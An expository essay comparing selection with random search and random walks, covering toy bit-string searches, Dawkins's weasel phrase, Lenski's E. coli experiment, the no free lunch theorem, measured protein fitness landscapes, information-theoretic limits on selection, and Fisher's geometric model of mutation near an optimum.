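# Optimisation and random walks: how selection finds good solutions, and when chance takes over

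## What selection adds to random change

Optimisation is any process that reliably moves towards higher values of some measure. A random walk is a chain of random steps in which every step is kept, whatever its effect on that measure. Many optimisers also use random steps. Natural selection works on accidental changes to genes, and the usual way of training a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights) uses a random sample of the training data at each step. Chance alone would almost never produce an eye, or a program that recognises faces. Evolution produced eyes through selection, in which some variants survive or multiply more than others because of how they perform.

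A long-running experiment with bacteria shows random change and selection working together. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium. Each day, as he describes in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, 1% of every population goes into a fresh flask, where the cells multiply a hundredfold (about 6.7 generations) until the glucose runs out. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so spontaneous mutations supply all the variation. *Increased susceptibility to repeated freeze-thaw cycles in Escherichia coli* reports that average fitness, measured by direct competition between evolved and ancestral cells, rose by about 70% over the first 20,000 generations. *The stagnation paradox* points out that this does not mean the evolved bacteria grow 70% faster on their own; in separate flasks they yield fewer cells than the ancestor.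 After 50,000 generations, *The landscape of transcriptional and translational changes over 22 years* found that the twelve populations shared few of the mutations that had arisen by chance, but had very similar patterns of gene activity.

### Ten zeros and ones

A toy example makes it easy to count how much selection contributes. It uses strings of ten positions, each holding a zero or a one. The 2^10 = 1,024 possible strings form the search space, the set of all candidates a process could produce. The objective, the quantity used to compare candidates, is the number of ones in a string. Biologists call such a quantity fitness, while machine-learning researchers call it a loss if training lowers it or a reward if training raises it. The starting string is all zeros, and the best one is all ones.

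Random search draws each string independently of the earlier ones. Each draw has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being all ones, so the average wait is 1,024 draws. Doerr (2018) notes in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* that the wait follows a geometric distribution, so it varies widely. Half of all runs finish within about 710 draws, and one in ten needs more than 2,350.

The random walk flips one randomly chosen position at each step and keeps every flip. Write t(x) for the average number of steps still to go from a string with x ones. A flip adds a one with probability (10 − x)/10 and removes a one with probability x/10, so

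t(x) = 1 + ((10 − x)/10) · t(x + 1) + (x/10) · t(x − 1), with t(10) = 0.

*Hitting time for quantum walks on the hypercube* (Krovi and Brun) uses this recurrence as the classical benchmark for its quantum version. For ten positions it gives t(0) ≈ 1,187, slightly worse than random search. The walk spends nearly all of that time trying to get the last position right. It first reaches nine ones after about 164 steps, but nine out of ten flips from there remove a one, so it tends to drift back towards strings with about half ones, which are the most common. *Finding hitting times in various graphs* (Rao, 2012) proves that a walk of this kind needs 2^d − 1 steps on average to reach a target one flip away, where d is the number of positions. For ten positions, that is 1,023 steps.

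Now leave the flips as they are and add one rule: if the score falls, put the old string back. With x ones in place, a flip improves the string with probability (10 − x)/10, so the average wait for the next gain is 10/(10 − x) steps. No gain is ever lost, and the waits simply add up:

10/10 + 10/9 + ... + 10/1 = 10 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10) ≈ 29.

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) derives the same sum for a collector who receives random coupons until she owns every kind. Starting from a random string instead of all zeros cuts the average to about 22, because a random string usually has some ones already.

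| Process | What carries over to the next step | Average steps to nine or more ones | Average steps to ten ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | Nothing | 93 | 1,024 |
| Random walk | Every flip | 164 | 1,187 |
| Selection | Flips that do not lower the score | 19 | 29 |

The figure of 19 follows from a formula for intermediate targets in *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020). The last position takes the longest with selection too, at ten of the 29 steps, compared with 1,023 steps for the random walk.

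Selection speeds up the search only if strings short of the target differ in score, however. Suppose the string of ten ones scores one point and every other string scores zero. No flip short of the target lowers the score, so the rule accepts them all, and the search becomes the random walk again, with its 1,187 steps. Doerr (2018), in *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics*, calls this all-or-nothing score "needle" and notes that every reasonable randomised method needs time exponential in the length of the string.

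Some scores can also trap the search far from the best string. When the score is the number of ones, every string except the best has at least one flip that improves it. But suppose all zeros scores five and every other string keeps its score. Every flip from the start now leads to a score of one, so the rule rejects it and the search never moves. All zeros has become a local optimum, a point that no small change improves although better points exist farther away. The random walk does not depend on scores, so it still reaches ten ones in an average of 1,187 steps.

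Unlike strings, which change in whole flips, network weights can change by very small amounts, so the objective has a slope at most settings. The gradient gives the direction in which the objective rises fastest and how steep the rise is. A method that can compute the gradient can estimate which small steps will help before taking any, which the flipping rule cannot do.

### The conditions for selection

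Unlike the other two searches, the 29-step search meets all three conditions for cumulative selection given in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026). The features of some entity must vary at random, its different states must differ in how long they persist, and the variation must be slow enough for earlier gains to survive it. Biologists would call the third condition heredity, but retention is a more general word.

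The random walk has both variation and retention, since each step keeps nine of the ten positions. But every string lasts exactly one step, whether it is good or bad. Under selection, a string with no ones lasts one step on average and a string with nine ones lasts ten. Arthur excludes genetic drift, the change in gene frequencies caused by chance in who reproduces, because, as in the random walk, nothing about a variant makes it last.

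Random search lacks retention, and a search can lose retention without any change to its selection rule. If each step flips each position with probability one half, every trial string is a fresh random draw, even though the old string is still restored whenever the score falls. The average wait for ten ones then goes back up to 1,024 steps.

Arthur's recipe generalises a much older one. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

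1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations.

While these hold, he argued, the population will evolve. The list deliberately specifies no mechanism of inheritance, and it does not require scarcity. For example, two bacterial strains in an excess of nutrients are under selection if one divides faster. The list does not require organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of a copying enzyme and chemical building blocks. Copying errors produced variants, including one that resisted a chemical that hinders copying. With the chemical present, this variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes;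 without it, both doubled every minute. At those rates, an hour with the chemical would leave about 40,000 copies of the resistant type for each copy of the original, as long as the ingredients lasted.

The wording has drawn criticism. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observes that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. Lewontin's later versions count offspring, which causes another problem. For example, two types of cell might always split in two, type A every day and type B every second day. Both leave two offspring per parent, but A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by only about 1.4. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations that satisfy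 the conditions but do not change, because selection holds several variants in a stable mixture. These cases matter for an exact definition, but the core conditions are still variation, some inheritance of it, and success that depends on it.

Whether sorting alone counts as natural selection is a harder question. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, disease kills type B faster than type A and neither type reproduces. He largely sides with those who regard such culling as only a part of natural selection. The ten-position string suggests why the distinction is worth keeping. The best of ten random strings has between seven and eight ones on average, and further sorting among those ten cannot improve on it. Getting to ten ones takes cumulative selection, in which each round varies the strings kept from the last.

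### Random with respect to need

Mutation is random in the sense that it occurs without regard to whether it would help the organism. *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance* distinguishes this accepted meaning from the false claim that mutations fall evenly across the genome. People often confuse the two. The overall mutation rate can also change. Four of Lenski's twelve populations evolved defects in DNA repair and began to mutate much faster, but this increased mutations of every kind, not just useful ones.

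Mutations arise at random, while selection tends systematically to make the useful ones more common, as *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* explains. In the string, flips hit positions regardless of what those positions hold. The rule favours ones only afterwards, through which flips it keeps.

*Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement* departs from the standard account of mutation. It defends a theory on which the probability of each adaptive mutation depends on complex information already in the genome, so that mutations are neither accidents nor direct responses to need. Even if that theory were right, selection would still play a role. Godfrey-Smith leaves randomness out of his conditions because selection can act on variation that is already biased towards helpful changes, although selection then explains less of the result.

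Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, as cumulative selection because weights near an optimum change less and so persist longer. This seems to stretch the term, because the steps of gradient descent already point roughly towards lower loss. Most of the improvement comes from that direction, and differences in persistence explain little of it.

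### Two meanings of "optimiser"

So far, "optimiser" has meant a process, such as natural selection, gradient descent or the rule that restores the old string. The word is also used for something such a process can produce: a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. A wolf working out how to cut off a deer is an optimiser in this second sense. The string of ten ones is not, because it does nothing, although optimisation produced it. Knowing that selection produced something therefore does not tell us whether it pursues goals, or which ones. The wolf's goal is to catch the deer, not to change gene frequencies. In machine learning, a system that is produced by training and searches in this way is called a learned optimiser. Whether training produces one is a separate question from whether it lowers the loss.

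"Evolution optimises" uses the first sense. It means that heritable variants that do better here and now tend to become more common. Natural selection involves no plan, unlike selection by breeders, who have a particular animal in mind. Arthur models evolution as a search for a fixed phrase so that he can calculate how long a given adaptation would take, but he notes that evolution has no set target. Lenski's bacteria lived at a steady 37°C, where the ability to survive freezing and thawing gave cells no advantage. After thousands of generations, they had become more vulnerable to repeated freezing and thawing.

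Foresight would also allow a temporary loss for the sake of a later gain. When the string of all zeros scores five, the first flip towards ten ones drops the score to one, but every later flip can raise it. The rule always rejects that first flip because it compares the current string only with the next one proposed.

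## How keeping partial gains shortens a search

Keeping partial gains speeds up the search for a string of ten zeros and ones, but random search also finds it. For much longer targets, random search would in practice never finish. The best-known illustration is a line from *Hamlet* that Richard Dawkins used in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Without spaces, it reads METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL and has 23 letters. Arthur treats it as the combination to a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and assumes one guess a second.

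### Three search times

The target has L letters, each from an alphabet of b letters. In random search, every wheel spins on every guess. Each wheel shows the right letter with probability 1/b, so all L wheels are right at once with probability 1/b^L, and the average wait is b^L guesses. For the phrase, that is 26^23, or about 3.5 × 10^32 guesses. At one guess a second, this would take about 10^25 years, roughly a quadrillion times the age of the universe.

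Now suppose that a wheel stops when it shows the right letter, but only if every wheel to its left has stopped. Each wheel needs b tries on average, so all L wheels need bL tries. The spin that stops one wheel is also the first try for the next, so this total counts L − 1 spins twice, and the average number of spins is bL − (L − 1). For the phrase, that is 598 − 22 = 576 guesses, or just under ten minutes.

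The search is faster still if any wheel stops as soon as it is right, whatever the others show. While d wheels are still wrong, each spin has a chance of about d/b of fixing one of them, so the next letter takes about b/d guesses. Adding up the waits from d = L down to d = 1 gives

b × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/L) ≈ b × (ln L + 0.577),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The phrase now takes about 96 seconds.

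The table also covers an example that Arthur takes from the philosopher Karen Neander, a lottery ticket with seven numbers between 1 and 30.

| Rule | Average number of guesses | Dawkins's phrase (L = 23, b = 26) | Neander's ticket (L = 7, b = 30) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | b^L | 10^25 years | 690 years |
| Keep gains, fixed order | bL − (L − 1) | 9.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Keep gains, any order | about b(ln L + 0.577) | 1.6 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

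The three times grow very differently with length. Doubling the phrase to 46 letters would square the number of guesses for random search, double the time of the ten-minute search, and add only about 18 seconds to the search that accepts letters in any order.

Arthur illustrates the role of order with a word puzzle, turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed, four changes are enough (HEAD, TEAD, TAAD, TAID, TAIL). If every step must be a real word, the player needs a detour such as HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. In biology, the equivalent of a real word is an offspring that can survive. Some detours are very long, and sometimes no path exists. Arthur's fixed-order case assumes that exactly one path works, but most real cases probably lie between one path and all of them.

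The lock also makes the search easier by showing which letters are right, whereas selection usually acts on an overall score. Suppose the searcher learns only the number of correct letters, spins one randomly chosen wheel at a time, and turns it back if the number falls. With d letters wrong, the chance of a gain on each guess is d/23 × 1/26, and the average total rises to about 2,230 guesses, or 37 minutes. That is much longer than 96 seconds, but still far less than 10^25 years.

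### Why more searchers hardly help

A natural reply is that evolution has many organisms searching at once. N independent searchers cut the average wait of random search from b^L to b^L/N. Turned around, this means that N searchers making T guesses each can expect to find a target of length

L = log(TN)/log b.

One searcher making a billion guesses can find about six letters. A billion searchers making a billion guesses each can find only about twelve, because each additional letter requires 26 times as many guesses. They would still need about 800,000 times the age of the universe to find the full phrase.

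Arthur applies this to "lucky Gaia", the idea that the galaxy has so many planets that one was bound to have a self-regulating climate by chance alone. He puts the number of planets at about 10^12, which would be enough random tries to find eight letters of the lock. Nobody knows how many letters a stable climate would correspond to, or how many different arrangements would produce one, so neither this comparison nor the large number of planets settles whether Earth's climate needed selection.

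When the target is short, having many searchers can make up for not keeping partial gains. In Arthur's simulations with a four-letter alphabet, a large group of random searchers sometimes beat an equally large group that kept its gains. Once the target was long enough, the group that kept its gains always won.

Arthur also uses these search times to define a complex adaptation as one that random search would take an extremely long time to find. The definition doesn't depend on how intricate the result looks, since a row of 23 identical letters is as hard to hit as the line from *Hamlet*. It does depend on the starting point, so two limbs where there were none are complex in this sense, but a slightly longer limb is not.

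### The error threshold

So far we have assumed that a correct letter stays correct, but copying errors in genes can undo earlier gains. We can include such losses by letting each correct wheel spin again with probability ν at every step, while each wrong wheel spins with probability μ (which is 1 in the lock). If ν is also 1, no gains carry over and the process is random search again.

Arthur defines the error threshold as the value of ν above which gains no longer accumulate. When letters can come in any order, he finds

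ν = μ / ((b − 1)(L − 1)).

For the phrase, this is 1/550. At that rate, a complete phrase loses a letter about every 25 seconds, and the lock takes about 26 seconds to find it again. All 23 letters are right about 36% of the time. With ten times as many slips, the complete phrase appears for only about one second in 5,500. The search therefore gets worse gradually around the threshold, rather than suddenly becoming random. The threshold is roughly proportional to 1/L, so a longer phrase needs a lower slip rate.

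For letters in a fixed order, Arthur's formula gives a much higher threshold, about 4.3% per wheel. The formula compares the length of the phrase with the stretch of correct letters likely to survive one step. It leaves out the time needed to rebuild lost letters, so 4.3% is safer treated as an upper limit.

The biochemist Manfred Eigen described a similar limit for genomes, the error catastrophe, in which mutation breaks up good sequences faster than selection can restore them. *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* (Altenberg, 2019) describes selection as a growth operator, which concentrates a population on the types that multiply fastest, and mutation as an operator that disperses it. Together they perform the search. Choosing among several copies also makes the search more robust than one with Arthur's single lock, because a copy that has lost none of its gains can be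 used to start the next round.

### What the lock leaves out

The most important omission is that evolution has no set target. What counts as fit depends on the environment and on other organisms, and both change. The phrase stands for a single peak in fitness. That is at best an approximation of evolution over a fairly short period, though it fits selective breeding better.

Many different outcomes might have worked just as well, but random search could still be far too slow to find one. If a trillion different phrases would open the lock, random search would still take around 10^13 years, hundreds of times the age of the universe.

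The lock also leaves out the time a new letter takes to spread through a population. In standard models, a beneficial mutation spreads through a population of N in a time proportional to log N, and a neutral one in a time proportional to N. Useful variants arise sooner in a larger population but can take longer to spread. Real genomes also change in length, and many traits vary continuously. These complications change how long the search takes, but none makes b^L guesses feasible.

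### What the objective must be like

To keep partial gains, a search needs an objective that gives credit for partial success, which the all-or-nothing score for ten-position strings did not. Similar candidates should also tend to have similar scores. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* calls an objective smooth if small changes to a candidate come with small changes in score, and rugged if the distance between candidates is essentially unrelated to their scores.

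Computer scientists have proved how much this matters for a simple evolutionary algorithm. It starts from a random string of n zeros and ones. At each step it copies the string, flips each position of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy unless the copy scores lower. Unlike the rule for the ten-position string, it can flip several positions at once, so it can in principle jump from any string to any other.

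Let the score be the number of ones, and suppose d positions still hold a zero. The chance of flipping exactly one of those and nothing else is

d × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1) ≥ d/(en), where e ≈ 2.718.

The next gain therefore takes at most en/d steps on average, and the whole search takes at most en × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n), which grows like n log n. For n = 100, the limit is about 1,410 steps. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002) proved in *On the analysis of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm* that a limit of order n log n also holds when the score is a weighted sum of the positions, so that some count for more than others.

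If the string of all ones is the only string that scores, the same algorithm needs about 1.6 × 2^n steps on average to find it, or about 2 × 10^30 steps for n = 100.

A misleading score can make selection worse than random search. Suppose all ones is still the best string, but the other strings score higher the fewer ones they have. The algorithm then moves toward all zeros, and from there it can only reach the best string by flipping every position in the same step. That takes n^n steps on average to happen. For n = 10 that is ten billion steps, compared with 1,024 for random search.

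### The no free lunch theorem

These examples raise the question of whether selection is better than random search in general. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that in one precise sense it is not. Take a finite search space X and a finite set Y of possible scores. An objective f assigns a score to every candidate, so there are |Y|^|X| possible objectives. Consider search methods that never score the same candidate twice, and write d for the list of the first m scores that a method obtains. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂, and any m,

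Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all possible objectives. With equal weight on every objective, each list of scores is equally likely under both methods. No measure of success based on those scores can therefore favour either of them on average. Even a method that always moves towards lower scores does as well as one that climbs.

If every assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely, the scores found so far carry no information about the remaining candidates. Nearly all of these assignments look like random noise, where searching near a good candidate is no better than searching elsewhere.

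Real problems are not a uniform draw from all possible objectives, so the theorem does not show that selection fails on them. For example, each of the 1,024 ten-position strings can serve as the target of a different objective, which scores every string by the number of positions that match the target. On every one of these objectives, the rule that flips one position and rejects losses needs about 22 steps from a random start, while drawing strings at random without repeats needs about 512. *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length* (Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, 2001) showed that all methods perform equally over a set of objectives exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another member of the set. These 1,024 objectives do not meet that condition, because shuffling the match counts would destroy the similarity between neighbours.

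The theorem rules out a purely mathematical argument that selection must work everywhere. We have to measure whether real objectives are smooth enough for it to work.

### Measured protein landscapes

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype, and the best genotypes are its peaks. In the late 1980s, Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues introduced the NK model, which generates landscapes of adjustable ruggedness. N is the number of positions in the genotype, and K is the number of other positions that influence each position's contribution to fitness. Geneticists call this dependence between positions epistasis.

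In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) compare two extremes of a model in which a genome of L = 5,000,000 DNA positions starts out random. Without epistasis, meaning that each position affects fitness independently, selection always reaches the best genotype and changes about 75% of the positions. If every position interacts with every other, evolution stops at a local optimum after only about ln(3L − 1) improvements, which is about 17 for this genome, or one position in 300,000. Any single change would then lower fitness, so the entire genome looks finely adapted even though selection has changed almost none of it.

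*The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes a simpler way to mix the two extremes, the Rough Mount Fuji model. The fitness of a genotype is −c × d plus a random number, where d is the number of differences from a reference genotype and c is the steepness of the slope. The landscape is one smooth mountain if c is large compared with the spread of the random numbers, and purely random if c is zero.

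Estimates for real molecules lie closer to the smooth end. *How far can you go?* reports how well each of the 1,048,576 possible DNA-like strands of length ten binds a target protein. The results fitted a K below 1. For protein folding, Aita and colleagues estimated a K between 1 and 3.

In 2023, *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* reported a study of dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that bacteria need for growth. Papkou and colleagues edited nine DNA positions in the *E. coli* gene for DHFR and measured the fitness of more than 260,000 genotypes in the presence of trimethoprim, an antibiotic that attacks the enzyme. They found 514 peaks. Models of rugged landscapes had predicted that populations would get stuck on low peaks under such conditions, as *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* recounts, but many paths of steadily rising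 fitness led to the highest peaks of the DHFR landscape. The same starting point often had uphill paths to several peaks, so which one a population would reach depended heavily on chance. The number of local optima is thus a poor guide to how difficult a search is, and the number of starting points that lead uphill to a good optimum matters more.

Newer work points in a similar direction, with exceptions. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* compares five protein landscapes. Three of them, including one for DHFR, vary three positions of a protein and have relatively few local optima, an accessible best variant, and mutations whose effects come closest to adding up. "Few" is relative to the other landscapes, though even 514 peaks among 260,000 genotypes is only about one in 500. On another landscape, TrpB4, the search method being tested was worse than rival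 methods at finding the best variant with 480 samples, but it still found many good ones.

*The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* simulated populations of RNA whose fitness depended on the shape into which a strand folds. For each set of pairing rules, it ran 1,000 populations on each of 200 random landscapes. With the natural rules, more than 80% of populations reached a highest peak on average, and four of the ten sets did markedly worse. The fitness values were random, so the way sequences map to shapes can by itself make a landscape easier to climb.

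Uphill steps alone can't reach every improvement. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* cites a computer experiment in which nearly a third of the improved variants required a temporary loss of fitness. The laboratory measurements also cover only a handful of positions, usually in one environment. Nobody can map a whole bacterial genome this way, because the number of possible genotypes has more than three million digits. The evidence suggests that the fitness landscapes of small parts of real proteins are often smooth enough for selection to find good variants, though not always the best.

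### Measuring selection in bits

Information theory provides a common unit for these comparisons, the bit, which is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities. Picking one phrase out of 26^23 takes about 108 bits (23 × log2 26).

Selection can supply only a limited amount of information at a time. Suppose a process draws N candidates at random and keeps the best. A given candidate can win only if it is drawn, and the probability of that is at most N times its probability of turning up in a single draw. Choosing the best of N therefore multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most N, which amounts to log2 N bits. This limit applies whether or not the score measures what people want. For a billion candidates, it is about 30 bits. At 4.7 bits per letter, that is about six letters, the number that a billion searchers add.

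To get 108 bits from one round, the process would need about 2^108 candidates. If it keeps its gains between rounds, each choice between two candidates can supply up to one bit, so 108 rounds and 216 candidates could be enough in principle. Real searches need more, because few choices split the remaining possibilities exactly in half. For example, the search that spins one wheel and uses only the number of correct letters gains about 0.05 bits per guess.

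The lock that accepts letters in any order gains about 1.1 bits per guess, more than a simple choice between the old string and the new one could supply. It gains more because it checks its 23 wheels separately, keeping the good letters from a spin and discarding the bad ones. An organism that reproduces without sex passes on its good and bad mutations together. Sex mixes the genes of two parents, which can separate a good mutation from bad ones, and this affects how fast genomes can gain information.

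### How fast genomes can gain information

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. The same measure gives 108 bits for the phrase. Kimura linked the rate of gain to the substitution load, which is the fitness a population forgoes while a better gene variant replaces an older one. Dividing the load by ln 2 gives the rate in bits. His estimate of the load gave 0.29 bits per generation, and a total of around 10^8 bits since the start of the Cambrian period about 500 million years ago.

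The cost of a replacement depends on how rare the better variant is at first. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post that collects results by Haldane, Fisher and Kimura, gives the cost as −ln p, where p is the variant's starting frequency. For a variant carried by one individual in 1,024, that is ten bits.

Worden reached a similar limit in 1995. In Worden (2022), the postscript to *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, he restates that the genetic information expressed in part of an organism's phenotype cannot grow faster than selection on that part allows, typically "a small fraction of a bit per generation". Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gave a simple version of the argument. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is three bits. He estimated about one bit per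 generation for mammals, shared among all the genes under selection in the species. A later *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* noted that a computer simulation did not seem to obey the limit.

In the chapter "Why have sex?" of his 2003 textbook on information theory, MacKay modelled genomes of G positions, each good or bad, with fitness equal to the number of good ones. The fitter half of each generation survives. The gain is about one bit per generation without sex, but with sex it can be of order √G, which is 10,000 for a genome of 100 million positions. Shuffling the parents' genes produces offspring whose numbers of good positions vary by an amount proportional to √G, and keeping the better half raises the average by a fraction of that spread. Selection narrows the spread, and the next shuffle restores it.

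MacKay's result depends on the effects of different genes adding up, and on a population large enough to maintain variation at many positions. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, trace much of the disagreement to the role of chance. Sex does not fully explain it, because Worden's derivation also allows for sexual reproduction.

They define information by comparing evolution with selection to the same evolution without it. If a genotype g has probability ψ(g) with selection and φ(g) without, the information in bits is

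D = Σ_g ψ(g) log2(ψ(g)/φ(g)).

If selection fixes n DNA positions completely and leaves the others random, D is 2n bits. The same formula applies to phenotypes and to whole populations. D for the phenotype is never larger than D for the genotype, which is never larger than D for the population, so it matters which one a limit refers to.

Their cost of selection, C, measures differences in reproductive success within a population, also in bits. If the fitter half produces all the offspring, C is one bit. They prove that information at the population level grows by at most k × N × C per generation in a population of N, where k is 1 without sex and 2 if selection acts on both parents. Kimura and Worden had set the limit at C, about N times lower.

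An example with a single new mutation shows where the factor comes from. Without selection, a mutation carried by one of N individuals has a 1/N chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. Selection could guarantee that it spreads by letting only the carrier reproduce. This supplies log2 N bits of information at a cost of log2 N bits, or one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection, which only slightly improves the mutation's odds in each generation and leaves the rest to chance, can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because much of it goes into making a variant spread faster than necessary. Kimura and Worden found the stricter limit because their models left out chance, so a variant could spread only if selection drove it all the way.

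Hledík and colleagues calculate that an effective population of 10,000 could, at a modest cost of 0.03 bits, accumulate 6 × 10^8 bits in about a million generations, a tenth of the maximum capacity of the human genome. This would take about two billion generations at Kimura's 0.29 bits per generation, which is close to what strong selection on one gene at a time achieves. The faster rate is a limit for favourable conditions. They consider it unlikely that evolution actually went so fast, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

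Selection is also needed to maintain information, because mutation keeps eroding it. Earlier work by Haldane and Eigen suggested that selection can maintain only about 1/μ functional positions, where μ is now the mutation rate per position. Hledík and colleagues find that weak selection with sex can maintain much more information for a given amount of selection. In one simulation, 40 individuals had 1,000 positions each, and selection on any single position was so weak that the better variant was present only about 67% of the time. Together the positions held 88 bits, not far short of the 108 in Dawkins's phrase, and the amount of selection needed was 0.0012 bits per generation. Without sex, the population maintained less information for any given amount of selection.

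## Why random changes near an optimum usually do harm

Mutation erodes earlier gains because most mutations that affect fitness lower it. Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, explained this with a geometric model in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Biologists made little use of the model until the 1990s (Tenaillon, 2014, *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*), but it is now a standard reference for work on adaptation. The argument requires only a smooth peak, so it also applies to other optimisers.

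### Fisher's geometric model

An organism has n traits, and each trait is one axis of a space. One point in this space has the best value of every trait. Fitness depends only on the distance d from that point, so it falls equally fast in every direction. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, which usually changes every trait a little. The mutation is an improvement if it moves the organism closer to the best point.

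Let a be the distance the mutation covers in the direction of the optimum. The rest of the movement is sideways, and Pythagoras gives the new squared distance as

(d − a)² + (r² − a²) = d² − 2ad + r².

This is smaller than d² exactly when a > r²/2d. A mutation therefore has to move far enough towards the optimum to offset its sideways movement. *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) states the condition in terms of a/r, the share of the mutation that points at the optimum, which has to exceed r/2d.

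With a single trait there is no sideways movement, and half of all mutations help as long as r is less than 2d. With two traits, d = 1 and r = 0.2, the share is still 47%. With many traits, a random direction divides its length among all the axes, so a is usually small. It has an average of zero and a standard deviation of r/√n, and for large n it closely follows a bell curve. The chance of improvement is then

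P ≈ 1 − Φ((r²/2d) / (r/√n)) = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

With n = 100 dimensions and a distance d = 1 from the optimum, a mutation of length r = 0.02 helps 46% of the time, one of length 0.2 helps 16% of the time, and one of length 0.6 helps only about 0.1% of the time. Over a very short step the surface of equal fitness is almost flat, so nearly half of all directions improve fitness. For a given n, the chance of improvement depends only on the ratio of r to d, so moving closer to the optimum has the same effect as lengthening the mutation. If r stays at 0.2 and d halves, the chance drops from 16% to 2.3%.

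Hwang, Park and Krug (2017) give a rule of thumb in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*. A mutation has a fair chance of helping only if its length is around d/√n or less, where d is the remaining distance to the optimum and n is the number of traits. For 100 traits, that is a tenth of the remaining distance.

Steps aimed straight at the optimum can also overshoot. A step longer than d, the distance to the optimum, crosses it, and a step longer than 2d ends farther from the optimum than it started. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) connects Fisher's argument to such steps. Tenaillon describes a biological case of overshooting, in which several mutations each raised fitness by reducing the expression of a burdensome foreign gene, but a combination of them reduced it too far.

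### The same result for any smooth peak

Fisher's peak is perfectly round, and real objectives rarely are. Close to any point x, however, a smooth objective f changes approximately as

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + g·ε − ½ εᵀQε.

Here ε is the perturbation, g is the gradient, and Q is the curvature matrix, which describes how quickly the slope decreases in each direction. The term with g can be positive or negative, but the term with Q always reduces the total if the surface curves downwards in every direction.

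Suppose that each coordinate of ε is an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ². The gains and losses from the slope cancel on average, but the losses from curvature do not, so

average change = −σ² tr(Q) / 2.

The trace, tr(Q), is the sum of the curvatures along all the coordinates.

The slope term has a standard deviation of σ|g|, where |g| is the steepness. Suppose this is much larger than the variation in the curvature term. We can then treat the curvature term as a fixed cost, and the perturbation helps whenever the slope term exceeds that cost:

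P ≈ Φ(−σ tr(Q) / 2|g|).

Fisher's result follows when the objective is −d²/2, which Tenaillon uses for the logarithm of fitness. Every curvature is then 1, so tr(Q) = n. The steepness at distance d is d, and a perturbation with variance σ² per coordinate has typical length r = σ√n. Substituting these gives Φ(−r√n / 2d), which equals 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d).

On a quadratic peak, where Q is the same everywhere, the average change from a mutation is the same at every distance from the optimum, although Fisher's argument is easily misread as saying that mutations become more harmful as an organism becomes better adapted. The spread around that average shrinks closer to the optimum, which makes a gain less likely. The table shows this for n = 100 and r = 0.2, with changes measured in units of −d²/2.

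| Distance from the optimum | Average change | Standard deviation | Chance of a gain | Average gain, if a gain | Average loss, if a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 31% | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 16% | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| 0 | −0.02 | 0 | 0% | none | 0.020 |

A harmful mutation lowers fitness about twice as much at distance 2 from the optimum as it does at the optimum. Far from the optimum, large gains from other mutations offset these losses. At the optimum no gains are possible, and every mutation of this length lowers fitness by exactly 0.02. Just below the optimum, nearly every variant is worse than the original, but differences between the variants can still indicate which direction is uphill, as a later section explains.

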